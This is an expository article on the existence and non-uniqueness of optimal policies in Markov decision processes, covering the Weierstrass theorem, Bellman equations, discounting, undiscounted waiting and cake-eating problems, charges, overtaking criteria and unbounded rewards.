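# When a formally specified objective has no maximizer or too many

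## What is a best policy, and when is one sure to exist?

An objective function assigns a number to each option open to an agent, and a maximizer is an option with the highest number. Economics, operations research, statistics and artificial intelligence all describe rational choice as taking the maximizer, which assumes that there is exactly one. There may be none, because for every option some other option scores higher, or there may be several. In either case, even a complete and precise objective does not determine what the agent does.

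### States, actions and policies

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each round, as Puterman and Chan (2022) describe it in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, the agent observes the current state s, chooses an action a from the set available in that state, and receives a reward r(s, a). The process then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The state and action together determine the reward and the probabilities of what comes next, so nothing else about the past is relevant. For example, when a retailer checks the stock every midnight and orders more, the stock level is the state, the order is the action, and the day's profit is the reward.

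A history is the record of states and actions up to the present. A policy, sometimes called a strategy, is a rule that specifies which action to take after every possible history. General policies can be extremely complicated because the number of histories grows exponentially with time, and two simpler classes are used most often in practice. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. Any of these policies can also be randomized, so that it specifies probabilities over actions instead of a single action.

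To compare policies one needs a number for each. A policy and a starting state together fix a probability distribution over endless sequences of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the value of the policy is an expectation computed from that sequence. The usual candidates are the expected total reward, the long-run average reward per step, and the expected discounted reward

V_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

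where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If no reward is larger than M in absolute value, then no discounted value is larger than M/(1 − γ), so the sum is always finite. With γ = 1 it may diverge. Puterman and Chan also give discounting a second reading: an agent that cares equally about all rewards, in a process that has probability 1 − γ of ending after each step, has exactly the same values, because γᵗ is the chance that the process is still running at step t.

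The supremum of all policies' values from state s, written V(s), is the least number that none of those values exceeds. It exists whenever the values have an upper bound, even if no policy reaches it. A policy is optimal if its value equals V(s) for every starting state s, and ε-optimal if its value is within ε of V(s) for every s.

### One maximizer, none, or several

A three-state MDP, slightly adapted from *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013), shows the difference. Only state 1 offers a choice. Action 0 gives no immediate reward and leads to state 3, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Each action i from 1 to k gives an immediate reward of 9(1 − e^(−Mᵢ)), where M₁, M₂, … are increasing whole numbers, and leads to state 2, where all further rewards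 are zero. If Mᵢ = i and k = 3, these immediate rewards are about 5.69, 7.78 and 8.55, so action 0 is the only maximizer.

If we delete action 0 and let the numbered actions continue without end, their values increase towards 9 without reaching it. The supremum is 9, but there is no maximizer, because action i + 1 always has a higher value than action i. If we instead keep the original actions and add one with a lump sum of exactly 9, two actions tie for the highest value.

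Mathematicians write argmax for the set of all maximizers, which has one member in the original model, none after the deletion and two after the addition. Puterman and Chan accordingly write that an optimal decision rule *belongs to* the argmax. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write an equals sign, as many authors do, and add that "some arbitrary rule" picks the policy if several are optimal. The choice doesn't affect value, since all members of the argmax have the same value by definition, but it can affect behavior. One of the tied actions above brings in everything on the first day, and the other brings in a small income forever. Changing the units of reward doesn't break ties, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement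 Learning* (2016), notes.

The arbitrary rule for breaking ties can even affect value. Lattimore and Hutter study agents whose discount weights change as they age. Such an agent may work out a new optimal policy at each step, follow it for one action and then discard it. The optimal policies tied at any step are equally good under that step's discount weights. But the sequence of first actions is also a policy, and Lattimore and Hutter point out that its value can depend on how the ties were broken.

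### The Weierstrass theorem

An upper semicontinuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its maximum, so its argmax is not empty. This basic guarantee is a form of the theorem usually named after Karl Weierstrass, although Bernard Bolzano had proved a version of it in the 1830s.

For the sets considered here, a set is compact if every sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member. In Euclidean space, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones. A function f is upper semicontinuous if its value never drops suddenly at a limit. That is, whenever points xₙ converge to x, f(x) is at least as large as every limit, finite or infinite, of a subsequence of the values f(xₙ). Every continuous function is upper semicontinuous.

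The textbook *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* proves the mirror-image statement about minima with a short argument about sequences, and the argument for maxima runs the same way. Pick options whose values climb to the supremum. By compactness, some of them converge to an option x that is itself available. By upper semicontinuity, x is worth at least the limit of those values, which is the supremum. Nothing is worth more than the supremum, so x is a maximizer. (The same steps show that the supremum is finite, because f(x) is.)

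Each condition matters, as one-line examples show:

- f(x) = x on the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. The supremum is 1, and the point that would reach it is missing.
- f(x) = x/(1 + x) on all numbers from 0 upwards. The function stays below 1 but the set has no end, and f keeps rising.
- f(x) = x for x below 1 and f(1) = 0, on the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. The set is compact, but the value collapses exactly where the maximum should be.

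The middle example is easy to misread. *Mathematical methods for economic theory* stresses that the set must be bounded, and that a bound on the function is not enough. It also notes that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The function −x² has a maximum at 0 on the whole real line, which is not compact. A function can also jump *up* at a limit and still have a maximum. If f(x) = 0 below 1 and f(1) = 1, the maximum is at 1.

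The endless list of lump sums fails in the same way, because actions 1, 2, 3, … do not converge to any action on the list. Adding a limiting action, "action ∞", would make the set compact. That action would be a maximizer if it paid 9, but if it paid 0 there would still be no maximizer, because value would drop from nearly 9 to 0 at the limit.

### Applying the theorem to policies

An MDP with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many stationary policies that do not randomize, so at least one of them has the highest value. But if an agent can use its whole history, there are uncountably many policies. Even with one state and two actions, left and right, a policy can follow any infinite sequence of lefts and rights, and there are as many of those as there are real numbers. We need the Weierstrass theorem to rule out the possibility that every one of these policies is worse than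 some other.

The set of policies is compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. A policy is a list with one entry for each history, and each entry comes from a finite set of actions, so the set of policies is a product of finite sets. Lattimore and Hutter define the distance between two policies as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they differ after some history, so policies that agree for longer are closer. There are finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many policies in any infinite sequence share one of them. Infinitely many of these also agree at the second step, and so on. Together, these shared choices define a policy, and a subsequence converges to it.

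For continuity, suppose that two policies agree for the first T steps. Their first T rewards then have the same distribution and contribute the same amount to both values. From there on the expected rewards can differ at each step by at most r_max − r_min, the gap between the largest and the smallest possible reward. The weights on those later steps add up to γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + … = γᵀ/(1 − γ), and therefore

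|V_π(s) − V_π′(s)| ≤ γᵀ(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, two policies that agree for the first 100 steps differ in value by less than 0.0003. This bound shrinks to zero as the number of shared steps T grows, so value is a continuous function of the policy. Both conditions of the theorem hold, so an optimal policy exists.

An example from Lattimore and Hutter illustrates this. An agent can collect a single prize whenever it likes, and the prize grows with waiting, reaching (t + 1)/(t + 2) after t steps. As t grows, the policy "wait t steps, then collect" converges to "wait forever", which earns nothing. With discounting, the values of these policies also converge to zero. At γ = 0.9, the values for t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, and they keep falling after that, so the best policy is to wait exactly two steps.

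The argument doesn't use the Markov property. Lattimore and Hutter allow environments that respond to the entire past, provided there are finitely many actions and observations and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also allow any discount weights for which the expected remaining value shrinks to zero over time, not only powers of γ. Weights with a finite sum meet this condition in every environment. Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + κt) with κ positive, have an infinite sum, and with them, whether an optimal policy exists depends on the environment. Leike's thesis makes much the same assumptions (bounded rewards, finite actions and percepts, summable discounting), with the stated purpose of keeping reward sums finite and ensuring that optimal policies exist.

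### The Bellman equation and greedy policies

Compactness shows that there is a best policy and little else about it. For all the argument reveals, the policy might be an infinite table with no pattern. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, does better:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The reason it holds is short. Whatever a policy does first, its continuation from s′ is worth at most V(s′), so V(s) cannot exceed the right-hand side. And the agent is free to take any first action and then continue with a policy whose value is as near to V(s′) as one likes, so V(s) cannot fall below it.

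The equation has only one bounded solution. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2024) gives the standard proof. The right-hand side of the equation is an operation that turns one guess at the value function into another. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, the operation's results differ by at most γδ. Because the operation shrinks all distances by a fixed factor, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that it has exactly one fixed point, which is the equation's solution, and that repeating the operation from any starting guess converges to it.

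An action is greedy in state s if it attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Gambling theory has the term "conserving" for an action after which the best achievable value is still as high as before, and here the two come to the same thing. Suppose that a policy always takes greedy actions. The equation then holds along its path without the "max", and substituting it into itself n times gives

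V(s₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + γⁿE[V(sₙ)].

The first part is the reward the policy collects in n steps. The second is the value the agent could still achieve after that. Since rewards are bounded, V is bounded, and the factor γⁿ drives the second part to zero as n grows. V(s₀) therefore equals the policy's own value, so the policy is optimal. The proof uses bounded rewards and γ < 1 only to make the second part vanish. Without discounting, it need not vanish, and a policy made of greedy actions can be a bad one.

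Choosing one greedy action per state gives a single stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. This is a stronger result than having a best policy for each starting state, since those policies could differ. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) identifies this as the critical point and proves it for finite discounted MDPs, following an earlier proof by Puterman. The proof is written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step mechanically.

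In the discounted case, a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it takes a greedy action in every state. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012) prove this under much weaker assumptions than finiteness in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*. If each of 20 states has two greedy actions, there are therefore 2²⁰, or more than a million, optimal stationary policies. The substitution argument does not depend on the policy being stationary, so an agent that alternates between tied actions by date, by its past or by coin toss is also optimal. Randomizing never gains anything because, as Puterman and Chan explain, a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged.

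A unique maximizer can be hard to find. Value iteration, which applies the Bellman operation repeatedly, starts in the three-state example from the guess that every state is worth 0. At first it values the lump sum of 8.55 above the endless income, because it has not yet counted most of that income. Action 0 comes out ahead only after 29 rounds. Feinberg and Huang built the example to show that this delay can be arbitrarily long. It grows as the lump sum gets closer in value to the endless income, and they choose the numbers Mᵢ so that it grows exponentially with the number of actions. Until action 0 comes out ahead, the computed value of state 1 is close to correct (in the small example it is 8.55 from the first round, against a true value of 9), but the recommended action there is wrong.

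### Beyond finite action sets

A finite list of actions cannot describe prices, doses or order quantities, which vary continuously. The existence theorem extends to such cases much as the Weierstrass theorem suggests. The classic reference is Maitra's *Discounted dynamic programming on compact metric spaces* (1968). In Light's statement of the result, the set of actions in each state is compact, rewards are bounded and upper semicontinuous in state and action together, and the probabilities of the next state vary continuously with both. The set of available actions may change with the state, provided that the actions available in states near a state s lie close to those available in s. Under these conditions the value function is upper semicontinuous and some stationary policy is optimal. With a continuum of states, the proof must also combine the best actions into a single measurable policy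 so that expected values are defined.

Others have worked directly with the space of policies. Schäl (1975) proved that this space is compact using the probability distributions over histories that the policies induce. Balder (1989) found weaker conditions under which the set of policies is compact and expected reward is upper semicontinuous, even when the available actions depend on the history.

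Compact action sets are not necessary either. Feinberg and colleagues minimize costs and allow an unbounded set of actions. Besides continuity conditions like those above, they require a condition on any sequence of states that converges to a limiting state. If one picks an action in each state and the costs stay below some fixed amount, a subsequence of those actions must converge to an action available in the limiting state. This implies that the actions costing no more than a given amount in any single state form a compact set, but it is a stronger requirement because it also applies across different states. For example, a shopkeeper may order any quantity if the bill grows without limit as the order does, whatever the stock, because very large orders cost too much to be optimal.

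When no best policy exists, or none can be used, at least one of these assumptions has failed. Without discounting, a sequence of policies can converge to a policy with lower value than the sequence approaches, and an agent that acts greedily may never collect the value available to it. If rewards are unbounded, the bound used to prove continuity no longer holds, and a set of policies that does not contain all its limits is not compact. Measurability becomes a problem when there are uncountably many states, and requiring the policy to be computable may exclude every maximizer. Ties can occur even when all the assumptions hold, because the theorems guarantee at least one maximizer but do not rule out others.

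## How can an endless future leave no best policy?

Suppose an agent can stop a process at any step t = 1, 2, 3, …. Stopping at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and never stopping gives 0. This is the growing prize problem from the previous section with the steps numbered differently. It had a best policy with discounting but has none without it.

### Waiting for a larger payment

Stopping at step 10 gives a reward of 0.9, stopping at step 100 gives 0.99, and stopping at step 1,000 gives 0.999. The rewards approach 1, so the supremum is 1, but no policy reaches it because stopping at step t + 1 always gives a higher reward than stopping at step t. Randomizing does not help, since an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

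The set of policies is still compact, so the Weierstrass theorem must fail on its other condition, upper semicontinuity. As t grows, "stop at step t" converges to "never stop", as it did before. But now the values along the way climb towards 1, while the limiting policy is worth 0, which no policy undercuts. (Stopping at step 1 also pays 0.)

A deadline ensures that a best policy exists, but only while the deadline is in place. An agent that must stop by step T does best to stop at step T. As the deadline moves later, the optimal policies for each deadline converge to never stopping.

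With discount factor γ, stopping at step t is worth γᵗ(1 − 1/t), so waiting one more step pays exactly when

γ(1 − 1/(t + 1)) > 1 − 1/t.

The left side equals γt/(t + 1) and the right side equals (t − 1)/t. Multiplying both by (t + 1)/t gives

γ > (t² − 1)/t² = 1 − 1/t².

The right-hand side rises with t, so waiting helps up to a certain step and never after it. The agent should stop at the first step t that is at least 1/√(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this threshold is about 3.2, so the best stopping time is 4. At γ = 0.999 it is about 31.6, so the best stopping time is 32. At γ = 0.99 it is exactly 10, and steps 10 and 11 tie because the payment grows from 9/10 to 10/11 and the extra factor of 0.99 cancels the gain.

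These cases differ only in γ, so the discount factor determines how long the agent waits. That is reasonable if γ measures something, such as an interest rate or the chance that the process will end before the next step. But people also use discounting just to keep sums finite, and they may not notice that choosing 0.99 over 0.999 also means choosing a wait of 10 or 11 steps over one of 32. Letting γ approach 1 doesn't avoid the choice, because the best stopping time then grows without bound and the optimal policies again converge to never stopping. No policy here is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, so none is Blackwell-optimal.

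### Eating a cake without discounting

Growth economics has a similar problem about consumption. A household owns a cake of size 1 that neither grows nor spoils. Eating an amount c in one period gives utility c/(1 + c), so each further bite in the same period adds less than the one before, and the household prefers to spread its consumption out. Eating everything at once gives 1/2. Eating N equal slices over N periods gives

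N × (1/N)/(1 + 1/N) = N/(N + 1),

which is 0.9 for 9 slices and 0.99 for 99.

No plan gives a total utility of 1. For every positive c, the utility c/(1 + c) is smaller than c, so if the household eats anything, its total utility is smaller than the amount it eats, which is at most 1. As N grows, the plans converge to one in which the household eats nothing and gets utility 0. This happens because the slice in each period shrinks to nothing, not because the household delays eating, as the waiting agent does.

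With discounting, an optimal plan again exists, and it again depends on γ. Under that plan, moving a little cake from one period of eating to the next must bring no gain. The marginal utility of consumption is 1/(1 + c)², so consumption must satisfy 1 + cₜ₊₁ = √γ · (1 + cₜ) for as long as the household eats. At γ = 0.9 the household eats about a third of the cake in the first period and finishes it in 6 periods. The cake lasts 20 periods at γ = 0.99 and 63 at γ = 0.999.

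In economies that can produce new goods, an undiscounted optimum sometimes exists. In a paper for a study week of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Koopmans added up future utilities per head in a simple model of production and allowed the discount rate to be positive, zero or negative. He found that zero was the smallest rate for which an optimal path exists. This matters for population ethics because the population in his model grows. Counting every individual equally therefore means giving more weight to utility per head in later periods, when there are more people. As Koopmans noted, this amounts to a negative discount rate, so no optimal path exists.

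Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, report a stronger argument that any complete ranking of allocations among infinitely many generations must involve discounting to guarantee an optimum. The cake seems to support this, but a coarse ranking can guarantee an optimum without discounting. Suppose the household ranks plans by their long-run average utility per period. The slices of a finite cake must shrink towards zero, so every plan has an average of 0 and is therefore optimal, including the plan to eat nothing.

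### A three-state process with no best policy

The waiting problem needs a separate state for every step, because the payment depends on how long the agent has waited. But a process with finitely many states can also lack a best policy. In *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) constructed one with three states, which they call the even-or-odd process.

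The agent starts in state 1 and chooses action T or B. Action T gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, which gives 0. Action B gives 0 and leads to state 3, which gives 1. From states 2 and 3 the process returns to state 1. In each block of two stages (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), the agent therefore receives a single reward of 1 and decides only whether it comes at the odd stage (T) or the even stage (B).

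The objective aggregates these rewards with a finitely additive measure, or *charge*, which assigns every set of stages a weight between 0 and 1. The set of all stages has weight 1, and the weight of the union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their weights. The value of a policy is the average of its expected rewards under these weights. Flesch and colleagues use *diffuse* charges, which give every single stage weight 0, so that only the distant future counts. An ordinary probability measure cannot do this, because its weights on the single stages must add up to 1. A frequency charge, for example, is a diffuse charge that gives a set its long-run frequency whenever that frequency exists, so the odd stages have weight 1/2. Under a frequency charge, all policies in the even-or-odd process have value 1/2, because every block contains exactly one reward.

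To obtain a process with no best policy, Flesch and colleagues mix two charges in equal parts:

- The first, μ₀, spreads its weight evenly over the odd stages. Under μ₀ alone, the agent should always choose T.
- The second, which we can call ν, gives weight 1 to the even stages, to the multiples of 4, to the multiples of 8, and to the multiples of every higher power of 2.

The charge ν arises as a limit. For each n, let μₙ be a charge that spreads its weight evenly over the multiples of 2ⁿ. The set of all charges is compact, so the sequence μ₁, μ₂, … has an accumulation point. Let ν be one. For n ≥ 3, every multiple of 2ⁿ is also a multiple of 8, so μₙ gives the multiples of 8 weight 1, and hence so does ν. The same holds for every other power of 2. No stage is a multiple of all the powers of 2, but a finitely additive charge can still give the multiples of each power weight 1.

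An agent can do well under ν while choosing B only rarely. Suppose that it chooses B just before every multiple of 2ⁿ and T in all other blocks. It then receives a reward at every multiple of 2ⁿ, so this policy is worth 1 under ν. It gives up the reward at one in every 2ⁿ⁻¹ odd stages, so it is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ under μ₀. Its value under the mixture is

½(1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹) + ½ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

With n = 3, the agent chooses B at stages 7, 15, 23 and so on, and the value is 7/8. With n = 10, the value is above 0.999. No reward is larger than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1, and the supremum is 1.

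No policy reaches it. Suppose one did, and let W be the set of stages at which the policy's expected reward is more than 1/2. The remaining stages must have weight 0, or they would pull the average below 1, so W has weight 1 under both μ₀ and ν. Either W contains a positive share of the multiples of 2ⁿ for some n, or it does so for no n.

In the first case, the expected rewards in each block add up to 1, so if the even stage at one of those multiples has an expected reward above 1/2, the odd stage just before it has one below 1/2. W then excludes a positive share of the odd stages, which contradicts its having weight 1 under μ₀. In the second case, every μₙ gives W weight 0, so their accumulation point ν does too, which contradicts W having weight 1 under ν. The argument uses expected rewards, so it also covers randomized policies.

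The near-optimal policies behave like those in the waiting problem. As n grows, the agent first chooses B later, so the policies converge to "always choose T". That policy gets nothing from ν and is worth only 1/2.

### The condition that restores a best policy

Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, studies objectives that satisfy the *time value of money principle*. Under this principle, one stream of payoffs is worth at least as much as another if its running total is at least as large at every stage. Receiving a payoff sooner therefore never makes it worth less. Neyman calls an objective *patient* if only the distant future counts. He proves that a patient objective satisfying the principle is linear and assigns every bounded stream a value between the limits inferior and superior of its running averages, which are the lowest and highest levels that the averages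 keep approaching. If the averages converge, the value is their limit.

Flesch and colleagues point out that, by Neyman's results, every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary, non-randomized policy that is optimal under all patient objectives that satisfy the principle. Any stationary Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal under all of them, so the agent can choose one without knowing which of these objectives it has.

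The objective in the even-or-odd process violates the principle. The multiples of 8 make up one eighth of all stages but have weight 1/2, so a stream that pays 1 at stages 8, 16, 24, … is worth 1/2. If each payment arrives one stage earlier, the stream is worth only 1/8, because ν gives stages 7, 15, 23, … no weight.

*The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) shows that in a finite MDP, every stationary Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal under every translation-invariant charge. A charge is translation-invariant if shifting a set of stages by one leaves the set's weight unchanged. This condition is weaker than the time value of money principle. For example, a translation-invariant charge can violate that principle by putting all its weight on a set of frequency zero, provided that the set contains longer and longer unbroken runs of stages.

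The proof compares policies over windows of N consecutive stages. Let v be the best long-run average reward from the starting state. In any window, a Blackwell-optimal policy's expected total reward is within some constant C of Nv, and no policy's expected total exceeds Nv + C. The constant depends neither on N nor on where the window begins. So no policy's average expected reward over a window can exceed the Blackwell-optimal policy's by more than 2C/N. By translation invariance, a policy's value stays the same if each stage's expected reward is replaced by the average over the N stages starting there. No policy's value can therefore exceed the Blackwell-optimal policy's by more than 2C/N, and since this holds for every N, no policy has a higher value. The replacement step fails for the even-or-odd process, because moving the multiples of 8 by one stage changes their weight from 1/2 to 1/8.

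The time value of money principle does not guarantee an exact optimum when the near and the distant future both count. Flesch and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state process. In state 1, the agent can collect a reward of 1 and stay, or accept a single reward of 0 and move to state 2, where every later reward is 3/2. The objective is half a discounted sum, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and half a diffuse charge, which can be a long-run average. The agent should move at some point, because the distant future is worth more in state 2. But each delay shrinks the discounted loss from the zero reward and leaves the value of the distant future unchanged. Moving at stage n is worth 5/4 − 1/2ⁿ⁺², which increases with n, and never moving is worth 1, so no policy is best. The waiting problem therefore arises even with only two states and bounded rewards.

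Neyman recommends such mixtures for problems like global warming, in which both the foreseeable and the distant future matter. He proves that for these objectives a finite MDP has, for every ε > 0, a policy that comes within ε of the supremum and still does so if the objective changes slightly. To build this policy, he chooses a date after which the weights of the single stages add up to very little, calculates backwards from that date, and follows a Blackwell-optimal policy afterwards. In the two-state process, an agent that follows this recipe collects its reward of 1 until the chosen date and then moves. The date depends on ε, so the tolerance for error determines how long the agent waits, as the discount factor did before.

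### Comparing running totals

Patient objectives give no weight to any finite number of stages, so an agent that maximizes such an objective can give up a million rewards at the start without losing value. Economists who wanted to treat all periods equally and still count each one turned to another criterion. Khalifa and Hurcan (2011) trace the problem to Ramsey's 1928 work on undiscounted growth, and the criterion to Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, who proposed it separately in 1965.

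The overtaking criterion compares two policies by their running totals of expected reward, whether or not those totals converge. Gale (1968), in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development*, distinguishes two relations. One policy *overtakes* another if its running total is larger from some date onwards. It *catches up* with the other if the limit inferior of its total minus the other's is at least zero, which means that for any positive amount, its shortfall eventually stays below that amount. A policy is optimal if it catches up with every other policy.

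Overtaking optimality can separate policies that tie under a coarser objective. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (2019) gives an example in which two first actions are both optimal for reaching a target state, but only one is overtaking optimal. Neither solving a related discounted problem nor minimizing the expected time to the target is guaranteed to find the overtaking optimal policy.

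Overtaking compares payoff streams in pairs, and a single number for each stream cannot always represent those comparisons. Neyman shows that no objective of the kind he studies always gives a higher value to a stream whose running total stays ahead by a fixed margin. This is because the weights these objectives give to single periods are either all zero or shrink towards zero. If they are all zero, an extra payoff in one period adds nothing. If they shrink towards zero, a payoff of 2 that is delayed long enough can be worth less than an immediate payoff of 1, although the stream with the 2 has the larger total from then on.

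For the waiting problem and the cake, overtaking changes nothing. The totals there converge, so some other plan with a larger total always pulls ahead. The criterion can also fail when the totals diverge. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, adapts an example from Denardo and Miller. The agent makes one choice, in state 1. The first action pays 2 and the second pays c. After that the process alternates between two other states, whatever the agent does, and pays 0 and 2 in turn. The two streams are

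2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ….

The first stream's running total minus the second's is 2 − c after an odd number of stages and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the stream with the larger total changes at every stage, forever. Neither action stays ahead, so there is no overtaking optimal policy, even though the process has only three states, no randomness and one real decision.

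Under a common variant of the definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better. Jonsson notes that this makes every policy in the example optimal. The incomparable pair therefore ties under this variant, although there is no optimal policy under the original definition.

One repair is to average the running differences over time. In the example they average 1 − c, so the agent should take the first action if c is below 1 and the second if c is above 1, and the two tie at c = 1. Jonsson calls this criterion average overtaking, and in finite MDPs some stationary policy is always optimal under it. He also gives a reason to prefer it to other repairs, in the form of five conditions on a ranking of reward streams:

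- Raising some rewards and lowering none makes a stream better.
- Exchanging the rewards of two periods makes no difference.
- If one stream, cut off at a date, is better than another for all sufficiently late dates, then it is at least as good overall.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
- Adding the same stream to both does not change it either.

If a ranking satisfies all five, then any policy that is optimal under it among stationary policies is also average-overtaking optimal among them.

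An aperiodic process, one without a fixed cycle, can also have no best policy. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (1999) reports that Brown had constructed one in which no policy is overtaking optimal, although one stationary policy is still best among the stationary ones. The paper adds an aperiodic process in which no policy is best even among the stationary ones.

Models of economic growth have the same problem. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016) recount the history in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*. Economists had known since Gale's 1967 work that they could not prove in general that an optimal path exists if the "golden rule", the best steady level of capital, was not unique. In 1970 Brock assumed a unique golden rule and proved that there is a path that no other path eventually beats by a fixed margin, a weaker condition than overtaking optimality. Peleg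 then observed that an example in Brock's paper has no overtaking optimal path.

Fabbri and colleagues study a continuous-time economy with two kinds of capital good. Consumption is 2/9 in the steady state, and it swings above and below 2/9 on other paths that circle the steady state. With a small positive discount rate, the steady state is optimal for an economy that starts there, and the circling paths are optimal for economies that start close to it. With a discount rate of zero, no overtaking optimal path exists from any starting point near the steady state.

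Gale's simplest growth example has one good, utility equal to the amount consumed, and unconsumed stock that doubles each period. Postponing a unit of consumption by one period turns it into two units, so for any plan that ever consumes anything, another plan overtakes it. A plan that never consumes has a total of zero, so any plan that consumes overtakes it. The gain from waiting has no upper limit here, whereas the waiting problem's payments stay below 1.

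## What happens when utility has no upper limit or the set of policies is incomplete?

Discounting gives the waiting problem a best policy because the payments stay below 1, so waiting longer eventually loses more to discounting than it gains in payment. If the payments grow as fast as the discount factor shrinks them, discounting no longer guarantees a best policy.

### Rewards that outgrow the discount

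Hordijk and Tijms (1971), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, showed this with a process whose main states are 1, 2, 3, …. In state i, the agent can move on to state i + 1 without a reward, or stop and collect a single reward of (1 − 1/i)γ⁻ⁱ. An agent that starts in state i and stops in state n does so n − i steps later, so at the start this plan is worth

γⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − 1/n)γ⁻ⁿ = (1 − 1/n)γ⁻ⁱ.

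The discount cancels, so the discounted value of stopping in any state is its reward in the undiscounted waiting problem multiplied by a constant. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, stopping in state 10 gives a reward of about 2.58, which has a discounted value of exactly 1. Stopping in state 100 gives a reward of about 37,000, which has a discounted value of 1.1. The supremum is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and no policy reaches it.

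Each state offers at most two actions, so the set of policies is compact, and every policy has a finite value. But value is not a continuous function of the policy. Two policies that agree for the first T steps can differ in value by a fixed amount, however large T is, because later rewards grow enough to offset the discount. As in the undiscounted problem, the limiting policy, "never stop", is worth 0. Hordijk and Tijms prove that every policy, including those that randomize or use the history, is worth less than γ⁻ⁱ.

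An example Derman published in 1965 left open whether an optimal policy must exist when rewards are unbounded. No stationary, non-randomized policy is optimal in that example, but an agent that takes one of the actions with probability 1/(2 + t) at step t has an infinite expected reward, which no other policy can exceed.

An optimal policy can exist even when rewards grow without limit, if they grow slowly enough. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) covers processes in which no reward at step k can exceed some number mₖ. If the usual compactness and continuity conditions hold, it is enough that the sum m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + … is finite. With γ = 0.9, rewards that grow by 10% per step meet this condition, because each term of the sum is 0.99 times the one before. Hordijk and Tijms's rewards grow by slightly more than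 11% per step, and the sum is infinite.

### Large payoffs with small probabilities

Unbounded rewards can also remove the best policy when there is only one decision. In an example by Feinberg and colleagues, the agent chooses among the actions 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and 0. Action 1/n leads to a payoff of n with probability 1/n and to a payoff of 1 otherwise. Action 0 always leads to a payoff of 1. All payoffs arrive one step later, so discounting multiplies every value by the same factor and doesn't affect the comparison. Before discounting, action 1/n is worth

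(1/n) × n + (1 − 1/n) × 1 = 2 − 1/n.

This is 1.9 for n = 10 and 1.999 for n = 1,000. The supremum is 2, and no action reaches it.

The action set is compact because it includes 0, the limit of the actions 1/n. The probabilities are also continuous, because as n grows, action 1/n becomes almost certain to lead to a payoff of 1, as action 0 does. Yet the value drops from nearly 2 to 1 at the limit, because about half the value of action 1/n comes from a payoff that grows as its probability shrinks, and action 0 has no such payoff.

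Feinberg and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring *uniform integrability*. Part of a policy's expected payoff comes from payoffs of at least L, and the largest such part over all policies must shrink to zero as L grows. In the example it is 1 for every L, because the agent can choose an n larger than L, and the payoff n then contributes n × 1/n = 1.

If payoff n has probability 1/2ⁿ instead of 1/n, the condition holds, because payoffs of at least 10 contribute at most 10/1,024 to any policy's value. Action 1/n is now worth 1 + (n − 1)/2ⁿ, and the actions for n = 2 and n = 3 tie for the highest value, 1.25. Every policy has a finite value in both versions, so finite values alone do not guarantee an optimum.

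Dufour and Genadot (2017) prove in *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes* that an optimal policy can exist even if rewards have no upper bound and the action sets are not compact. Roughly, they require that histories with extremely large rewards contribute very little to the expected total reward under every policy. One of their reward functions contains the term 1/√x, which grows without limit as the state x approaches 0. If the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, states below δ contribute only 2√δ to the expected value of this term, which is negligible when δ is small.

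### Infinite expectations

When expected values are infinite, many policies can tie. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and pays 2ⁿ if this takes n tosses. Taking n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each n adds 1 to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite even though the actual payment is always finite. A comment on the forum post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* describes the same gamble in years of life. If you live 2ⁿ years with probability 1/2ⁿ, your life is certain to end, but its expected length is infinite.

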